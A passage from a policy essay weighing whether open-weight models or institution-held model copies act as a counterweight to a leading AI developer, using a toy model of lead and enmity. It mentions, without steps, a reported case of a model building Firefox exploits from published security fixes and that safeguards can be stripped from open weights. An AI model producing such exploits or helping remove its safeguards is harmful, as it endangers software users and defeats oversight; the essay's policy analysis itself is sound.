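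The strongest reply is that a credible counterweight could also reduce enmity (e). Losing is terrible in the model because the winner takes everything, so it matters less if a counterweight prevents the winner from ruling over the losers. Halving the lead to 0.15 and enmity to 0.3 leaves the leader's care at 0.5, as before. A counterweight therefore makes the race more dangerous only if it reduces the lead by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity. Nobody has measured either effect, and companies also race for money, which a counterweight doesn't change.

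A related objection is that a lead gives a developer time to be cautious. A developer six months ahead can spend two months testing a dangerous model and still be four months ahead, while one that is two weeks ahead loses first place if it stops for a month. But nothing obliges a leader to use its lead for testing, and it could instead use those months to act while nobody can oppose it. An agreement among the leading developers to test for longer would give each of them time for caution without giving any of them an advantage, provided they could verify that the others were complying.

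Both objections apply mainly to policies that help rival developers build stronger models. They apply much less to giving a court, a parliament or a hospital's security team access to an existing model, because these institutions aren't competing to build one.

Misuse is the more serious objection to open-weight models. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built Firefox exploits this way for roughly $1,000 each, and they needed only one click from the victim. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

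Defenders benefit from the same models, as Hugging Face did, and Firefox's developers could close this opening by delivering repairs as soon as they publish them. A power company that updates its equipment once a year can't respond that fast, so a stronger open model may help attackers first. However, an open-weight model is useful as a counterweight mostly because its developer can't switch it off. A developer could provide the same protection without publishing the weights, by installing copies on machines that courts, ministries and broadcasters control. Those institutions would have to guard the copies well, and independent researchers and small newspapers wouldn't get one.
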